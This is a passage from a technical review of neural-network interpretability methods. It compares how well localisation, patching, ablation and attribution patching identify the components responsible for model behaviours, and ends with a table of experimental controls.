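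The test also covers only one animal in one model. Even with every layer trained, the effect fell from 9.92 to 1.58 points when the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always choosing the most probable valid one. Morgulis and Hewitt found that transfer also varies between training runs, which an interval based on repeated test questions would not capture. The result is therefore better evidence that there was no positive effect than that there was a negative one.

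If training the first layer is enough to produce the behaviour, this shows only that the behaviour can be controlled from that layer. A student whose layers are all trained may use other layers instead, so the earlier first-layer result is compatible with a peak that follows the teacher's steering window.

### Finding memorised text in chosen neurons

Experiments that write text directly into chosen weights allow exact scoring. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of a model, chose a random 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then asked each localisation method to find the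 neurons and measured

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{planted neurons that the method selected}}{\text{all planted neurons}}$$

Two of the methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from network pruning. They learn a mask over many neurons at once, switching off as many as possible while the model can still produce the sentence. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures the damage. Integrated gradients estimates each neuron's contribution from how steeply the output changes as the neuron's activity rises from zero.

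Chang and colleagues also tested text that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining. Because there was no known site to compare against, they ablated the selected neurons and measured how much of the target text, and of other memorised texts, the model could still reproduce. The table gives recall when the planted and selected sets each contained 0.1% of neurons, and the effects of ablating 0.5% of neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

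| Method | Planted neurons found, range across models | Fall in accuracy on target text, in points | Fall on other memorised texts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4–56.4% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 35.4–58.9% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8–53.5% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Zero-Out | 14.3–54.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Random neurons | about 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had planted, so the recall figures are also the share of selected neurons that were correct. About half of the best method's selections were correct, hundreds of times better than chance. When allowed to select five times as many neurons, Hard Concrete found between 68.0% and 93.7% of the planted ones. A fifth method, based on how active each neuron is, did worst overall but still far better than chance.

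These results look much better than the near-chance scores of the unlearning methods that Boglioni and colleagues tested, but Chang and colleagues scored methods on the neurons they identified, while Boglioni and colleagues scored unlearning methods on the weights they changed. Unlearning can work by changing weights that never stored the answer, so a low score does not mean that no method could have found the weights that did.

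The shape of the planted site also matters. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights throughout most of the network, whereas AlphaEdit rewrites whole matrices in layers 4 to 8, so no edit of that kind could closely match the scattered pattern. Boglioni and colleagues partly allowed for this by also scoring AlphaEdit and MemFlex only within the components they could edit, but this did not help. They also gave each method the most favourable of several scoring rules. The scores show that the edits did not single out the planted weights, but the experiment did not test whether these methods would recognise a fact planted in one layer.

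### Confining what training writes

Gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced, controls location from the start of training. The developer decides which data may update which parts of the network. In the version that Boglioni and colleagues used, each group of data $g$ has a mask $m^{(g)}$, and training on that group changes weight $i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,m_i^{(g)}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

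where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The weight learns from the group if $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 and ignores it if $m_i^{(g)}$ is 0. One use is to confine a harmful capability to a known region and remove that region later. *Gradient Routing* compares choosing the region to choosing a network's architecture, with intuition suggesting the options and performance deciding between them.

The original method can fail to confine learning to the target region. It masks the training signal as it passes backwards through a component's activations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that data meant for the target region can then still update the output matrices of attention and MLP blocks elsewhere, as well as any layers left unmasked. The paper's own method masks the weight gradients, as the formula above does. In its comparison, the original method balanced forgetting against retention about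 as well as weak filtering of the training data, but used computation less efficiently.

Even a perfect mask controls only which weights the chosen data changes directly. Boglioni and colleagues mixed the planted personal details with ordinary text that updated every weight, so the rest of the network could adapt to the changes in the masked weights. Resetting only the masked weights to their earlier values would test how much of the planted knowledge depends on them.

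Their preliminary tests also suggest that a model can store the same facts in very different arrangements of weights. Masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons allowed about as much memorisation as masks made of scattered weights. Mask size mattered more. Neither model memorised enough to be useful with 1% or 2% of the eligible weights per group, and 5% was the smallest share that worked. Training without masks produced considerably more memorisation, so ordinary training is likely to spread such details over more weights than these experiments allow.

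### From planted sites to ordinary training

Chang and colleagues' two tests ranked the five methods in the same order overall. Methods that were better at finding planted neurons were also better at finding neurons whose removal erased naturally memorised text. This is the best evidence that planted tests are relevant to ordinary behaviour, and it suggests that they are useful for choosing between methods, at least for memorised text in MLP neurons.

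Planted behaviours are a poorer guide to how accurate a method will be on a behaviour that nobody planted. Recall was generally higher when the planted set was 0.1% of neurons than when it was 1%, possibly because the information was more concentrated and so easier to find. Naturally memorised text seems to be less concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, ablating neurons spread over many layers erased a target text more effectively than ablating the same number in a single layer. The one exception was the bottom layer tested, where ablation also badly damaged other memorised texts.

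Memories formed in pretraining also seem to overlap. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for several addresses. With planted text, the experimenter could tell which explanation was right by comparing the selected neurons with the known site, but the site of text memorised in pretraining is unknown.

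Preferences and misalignment are even less like the behaviours in these tests, because a preference can affect many kinds of answer, while a memorised sentence has one correct continuation. Hatami and colleagues caution that preferences arising naturally in training may transfer differently from the ones they induced. Morgulis and Hewitt's result applies most directly to biases that a single direction can represent, and they doubt that all biases can be represented that way.

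Failure on a planted behaviour can therefore be more informative than success. There is little reason to trust a method on a diffuse site if it misses a concentrated one of the kind it was designed to find. But a method that finds the planted site may still select neurons for a behaviour that has no specific site, because methods like those Chang and colleagues tested always return a fixed share of neurons. A useful control would train the same text into all the weights and check whether the method's selections became less consistent or less effective. Without this control, a recall of 50% on planted neurons does not mean that half the neurons selected for refusal or honesty are the right ones.

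## Why patching, ablation and retraining disagree

Patching, ablation and retraining can give conflicting results on the same component even when researchers carry them out correctly, partly because each replaces the component's output with a different value. The rest of the model may also respond to the change, or the change may put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

### Contrast and level

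Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses a model that makes a yes-or-no decision according to the sign of a sum. In simplified notation,

$$s(x)=s_0(x)+\sum_i\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the output of component $i$ on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is its weight in the decision, and $s_0(x)$ covers everything else. Patching component $i$ from input $A$ into a run on input $B$ replaces $\alpha_i(B)$ with $\alpha_i(A)$, while ablation replaces it with zero. The resulting changes in $s(B)$ are

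$$\text{patching: }\ \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: }\ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

Patching therefore measures the component's contrast between two inputs, and ablation measures its level on one of them.

Suppose two components each have a weight of 1 and an output of +2 on $A$ and −1 on $B$, and nothing else contributes. The sum is +4 on $A$ and −2 on $B$. Patching one component from $A$ raises the sum on $B$ by 3, to +1, which flips the decision. Ablating the same component raises it by only 1, to −1, so the decision stays the same. A researcher who used only patching would conclude that either component controls the decision, while one who used only ablation would conclude that neither matters.

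Ablation can also have an effect where patching has none. Suppose one component contributes −3 on both inputs and the rest of the model contributes +7 on $A$ and +1 on $B$, so the sums are again +4 and −2. Patching the component changes nothing, because its contribution is the same on both inputs, but ablating it raises the sum on $B$ to +1.

Training is less constrained than patching or ablation because it can give a component any output that reaches the target. If the first example had a third component with a weight of 1 and an output of zero on both inputs, patching or ablating it would have no effect. Training it to output +3 on $B$ would still flip the decision, much as trained edits at random heads made a model truthful. If a researcher ablates both original components, retraining on examples of the behaviour can restore the old answer by making the third component output −2 on $B$,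 although that component had no part in producing the answer before.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several alternatives to zero as the replacement value. One is the component's average output, which would be +0.5 in the first example and would bring the sum on $B$ to −0.5. Another is its output on a contrasting input, which makes the ablation identical to a patch. A third is whichever constant damages the model's predictions least.

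By contrast, Khemais proves that ablating a single component by removing a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as removing that direction from the activations those weights receive. In small trained transformers, the two methods never differed by more than 0.000008 logits.

Khemais also found the predicted disagreement in a trained network. The network saw pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and a token. With one marker, the token was the key to look up. With the other, the network first had to translate the token into the key. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP block between the two formats gave a median recovery score of 1.043 and flipped the answer in 85% of cases. When Khemais ablated the corresponding weights, the network still answered 57% of inputs in the affected format correctly. Nearly all its errors came from looking up the token without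 translating it, so the ablation had damaged the translation but left the lookup intact.

Ablating more components can replace one failure with the opposite one. In another of these networks, ablating one head made the network translate when it shouldn't on 93% of inputs in the first format, while the second format stayed 96.3% correct. When Khemais ablated the same head together with its layer's MLP block, the first format was 99.7% correct, but the network failed to translate on 97.7% of inputs in the second. The larger ablation had changed the sign of the average score of paired inputs.

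The additive model also leaves out the effect of attention heads on the MLP block in their layer. The block takes the heads' output as input, so ablating a head changes what the block computes. Across 39 ablations, the larger this side effect was, the less often the additive model predicted the network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais first saw a clean threshold in 14 of these ablations, but it did not hold in the other 25.

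### Interaction effects

Patching can give different results depending on its direction. A researcher can restore a component's clean output in a corrupted run, or put its corrupted output into a clean run. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the two effects differ by an interaction term.

Let $Y(r,c)$ be the measure of behaviour when the rest of the model runs on input $r$ and the component's output comes from input $c$, with + for the clean input and − for the corrupted one. The effects of restoring and removing the component's clean output are

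$$P=Y(-,+)-Y(-,-), \qquad N=Y(+,+)-Y(+,-)$$

and their difference is

$$I=N-P=Y(+,+)-Y(+,-)-Y(-,+)+Y(-,-)$$

Zhou used the same formula for early and late layers, with weights in place of activations. The usual estimate of a component's importance is $N = P+I$, so it includes both what the component does alone and how much that effect depends on the rest of the model.

Suppose the behaviour has a value of 1 when both the component and the rest of the model are clean, and 0 otherwise. Then $P=0$, $N=1$ and $I=1$. If the value is 1 when at least one of them is clean, then $P=1$, $N=0$ and $I=-1$. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss an important component completely. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions as a practical step towards separating sufficiency from necessity.

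For a smooth measure, the interaction is

$$I=\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_R$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_R$ is the change in what reaches later layers by other routes, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the measure as a function of the residual stream. The term vanishes if either change is zero, or if later layers simply add the two effects. It is also small when the prompts are very similar. Khemais's additive model has no interaction, yet patching and zero ablation still disagree in it, so patching in both directions will not detect that problem.

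Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads by $N$ and by $P$. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On another task, with less similar prompts, it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

That task is a standard interpretability test called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The corrupted prompts contain three different names, with none repeated. The measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

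One head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Removing it from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. The head therefore ranks 12th instead of first by the usual estimate.

Nine other heads help detect the repeated name. The usual estimate ranks all nine in the top 26, but ranking by restoration puts only one there. Their output is of little use unless other heads also process the repeated name. A ranking that leaves out this interaction therefore misses most of them, while one that includes it places some of the name-copying heads lower.

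Groups of components also interact, as the refusal blocks did. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the circuit, or set of components, that carries out this task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those 26 heads with corrupted ones, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

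### Backup components

Ablation can also understate a component's importance because other components make up for its loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. In the same task, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which earlier work had identified as backups, compensated for the loss. Ablating the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

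A backup may be impossible to find by testing heads one at a time in the intact model, because its ablation may have no effect until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much each head's effect grows once a set $S$ of main heads has been removed:

$$\text{growth}_u(S)=\mathcal E(u\mid S\text{ removed})-\mathcal E(u\mid S\text{ intact})$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is how much the model's predictions change when the researcher ablates head $u$. Subtracting the second term excludes heads that were already important.

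This method scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. The researchers also removed other sets of three heads, matched to the original three in depth, damage to task performance and overall effect on the predictions. Removing these sets gave a score of only 0.40, so the response depends on which heads are missing as well as on how much damage their removal does.

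In a further test, the main heads were removed while the outputs of the selected heads were held at their values from the intact model. The logit difference then fell sharply, which is good evidence that changes in the selected heads had been sustaining the answer.

The heads called "backups" may be of two kinds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the four documented backups that most resemble the main name-copying heads. Three had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated, so they work alongside the main heads rather than replacing them. The effects of other backups changed. One raised the logit difference by 0.05 before the ablation and by 0.31 afterwards, and another went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

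### Is the repair a response or a fixed opposition?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), challenges the idea that backups switch on after an ablation. It argues instead that some components always oppose a particular signal. When an ablation weakens the signal, their opposition weakens too, which can look like a repair.

Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different values and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

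They describe any replacement value $v$ as a dose:

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. In a run on the true statement, $m$ is 5 and $\Delta$ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. The ablation was meant only to remove the signal, but it pushes the neuron far past its value on the false statement.

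Within the normal range, from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=o_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $o_r$ is its contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma_r$ is its response to the core signal. Of 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted intermediate doses fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

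Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this account. Suppose $o_r=3$ and $\gamma_r=-3$. The component contributes nothing in the intact model, where the dose is 1, but contributes 3 when the core signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup, even though its contribution follows the same linear function of dose in both cases. The control with matched sets of heads does not rule this out, because a counterweight to one set of heads need not respond to another. Gradually weakening the signal is more informative, because the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, while that of a counterweight should change steadily.

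The straight lines are good evidence of fixed opposition in the components tested, but they do not yet show that it explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues selected most of those components by the words they promote or suppress, and their main experiments used one task with a one-word answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that several processes can occur together. It reports that removing ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one at a time, increased the contribution of backup heads in Pythia-410M, while heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. Whether self-repair has one explanation or several, a single ablation can understate what the removed component was doing.

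### States the model never normally reaches

Patching uses real activations, but combining parts of two real states can produce an unrealistic one. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with states that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce states outside the natural range for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common methods produced patched or reconstructed states outside the normal distribution, including one that patches only along the average difference between two groups.

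Such a state may be harmless. If $v$ is an unusual change that the next weight matrix $W$ cannot read, then $Wv=0$ and

$$W(h+v)=Wh$$

so nothing later in the model changes. A change that activates a dormant pathway is more dangerous, and it may alter behaviour that the experiment does not test. Whether this matters depends on the claim. A developer who only wants to control the answer may not mind, but a researcher who wants to explain how the model normally finds it should.

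Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought the states closer without making the intervention less accurate.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

A researcher who patches along a single learned direction can combine parts of the model's state in many ways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work by combining a part of the state that varies but has no effect with a part that could have an effect but never varies.

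They demonstrate this in a tiny network that copies its input. Its three hidden units have the values $(x,0,x)$, and its output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for every input. The third copies the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, exactly what an input of 5 would produce, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

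The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the name task. They learned a direction in the layer 8 MLP block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They then split the direction into a part that affects the block's output and a part that the block's output matrix maps to zero.

| What the researchers patched in the MLP block | Reduction in the logit difference |
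|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the readable part | 13.5% |
| Only the unreadable part | 0% |

Patching the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right name, while patching one direction within it removed almost half the model's preference for that name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared after removing the part that later layers cannot read, even though that part has no effect by itself. In the same kind of test, a direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which fell from 140.7% to 127.5%.

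Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights. A rank-one edit such as ROME could therefore install a new fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at almost any layer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They object, among other things, that the test fails in the tiny network. The third unit copies the input, but keeping only the readable part of its direction leaves 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

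The 20% figure depends on leaving the readable part shorter than a unit vector. Rescaling it to unit length, as an ordinary patch along a direction requires, raises the effect to 100%. For inputs of 1 and 5, the rescaled patch gives a hidden state of $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the result worse. The test still fails in this network, because the misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. A network with one output has only one readable direction, so both directions have the same readable part. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works in a larger network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the three units artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

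Wu and colleagues also object that patches in GPT-2's MLP blocks changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts about half the logit difference matters even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

The dispute is partly about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues regard the geometry as a real property of the network that interpretability methods should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues are more concerned with whether the network uses that property on ordinary inputs, which is the more relevant question for a claim about where a behaviour normally resides.

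Tanyel and Ayvaz use a simpler test, comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole state. Suppose switching between two inputs changes the state by $(1,0)$, but the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole change has no effect on the output. Patching only along the diagonal changes the state by $(0.5,0.5)$ and so moves the output by 0.5, even though the second coordinate is the same for both inputs.

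By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has an exaggerated effect, because patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole state reduced it by only 123.6%. The site may still be correct, but the extra effect is not evidence for it. A whole-state patch can also miss two real contributions that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a general explanation, since such cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP block between two components that communicate.

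### When fast approximations fail

Testing every component separately is slow in a large model, so many studies use attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of each patch from the slope of the output measure, without running the patch. If $M$ is the measure, $a$ is a component's activation and $\delta$ is the change a patch would make, then

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

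where $H$ describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching uses only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that the second term is the main source of error.

For example, suppose $M(a)=a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 1 to −1. The true effect is zero because both values have the same square. The slope at 1 is 2 and the change is −2, so attribution patching predicts −4. The second-order term is $\tfrac12\times2\times(-2)^2=4$, and adding it gives the correct effect of zero.

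Most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network. Across three model families, it was between 2 and 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave an error above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

Zhang and Wang therefore calculate the second term for the whole network, at about three times the cost of one backward pass. For large changes, they divide the patch into several small steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. To save time, they first calculate a reliability score:

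$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

A score close to zero means that the fast estimate is probably accurate. At a score around 1, as in the example, the error may be as large as the estimate itself. Correcting the estimate only makes it a better prediction of the patching result, so it will still include interactions and miss any components that patching would miss.

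### Controls for each problem

| Problem | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Patching measures contrast and ablation measures level | Run both on the same component, with more than one replacement value | The component matters under one intervention but not the other |
| Training creates a new role for a component | Train the same edit at matched random components | Random components work as well |
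| The effect depends on the rest of the model | Patch in both directions and calculate $I$ | $I$ is large compared with either effect |
| Backups hide the damage | Remove the component, then hold suspected backups at their normal outputs | The behaviour survives the removal but not the added freeze |
| A fixed counterweight looks like a backup | Change the signal gradually within its normal range | The contribution changes steadily, without a sudden rise |
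| Patching creates an unnatural state | Compare patched states with natural ones | Patched states lie outside the natural range |
| A learned direction uses a dormant pathway | Patch the whole state, then only the readable part of the direction | The learned patch has a much larger effect than either |
| Attribution patching is inaccurate | Calculate $\tilde R$ and run exact patches on a sample | $\tilde R$ is near or above 1, or the exact results differ |
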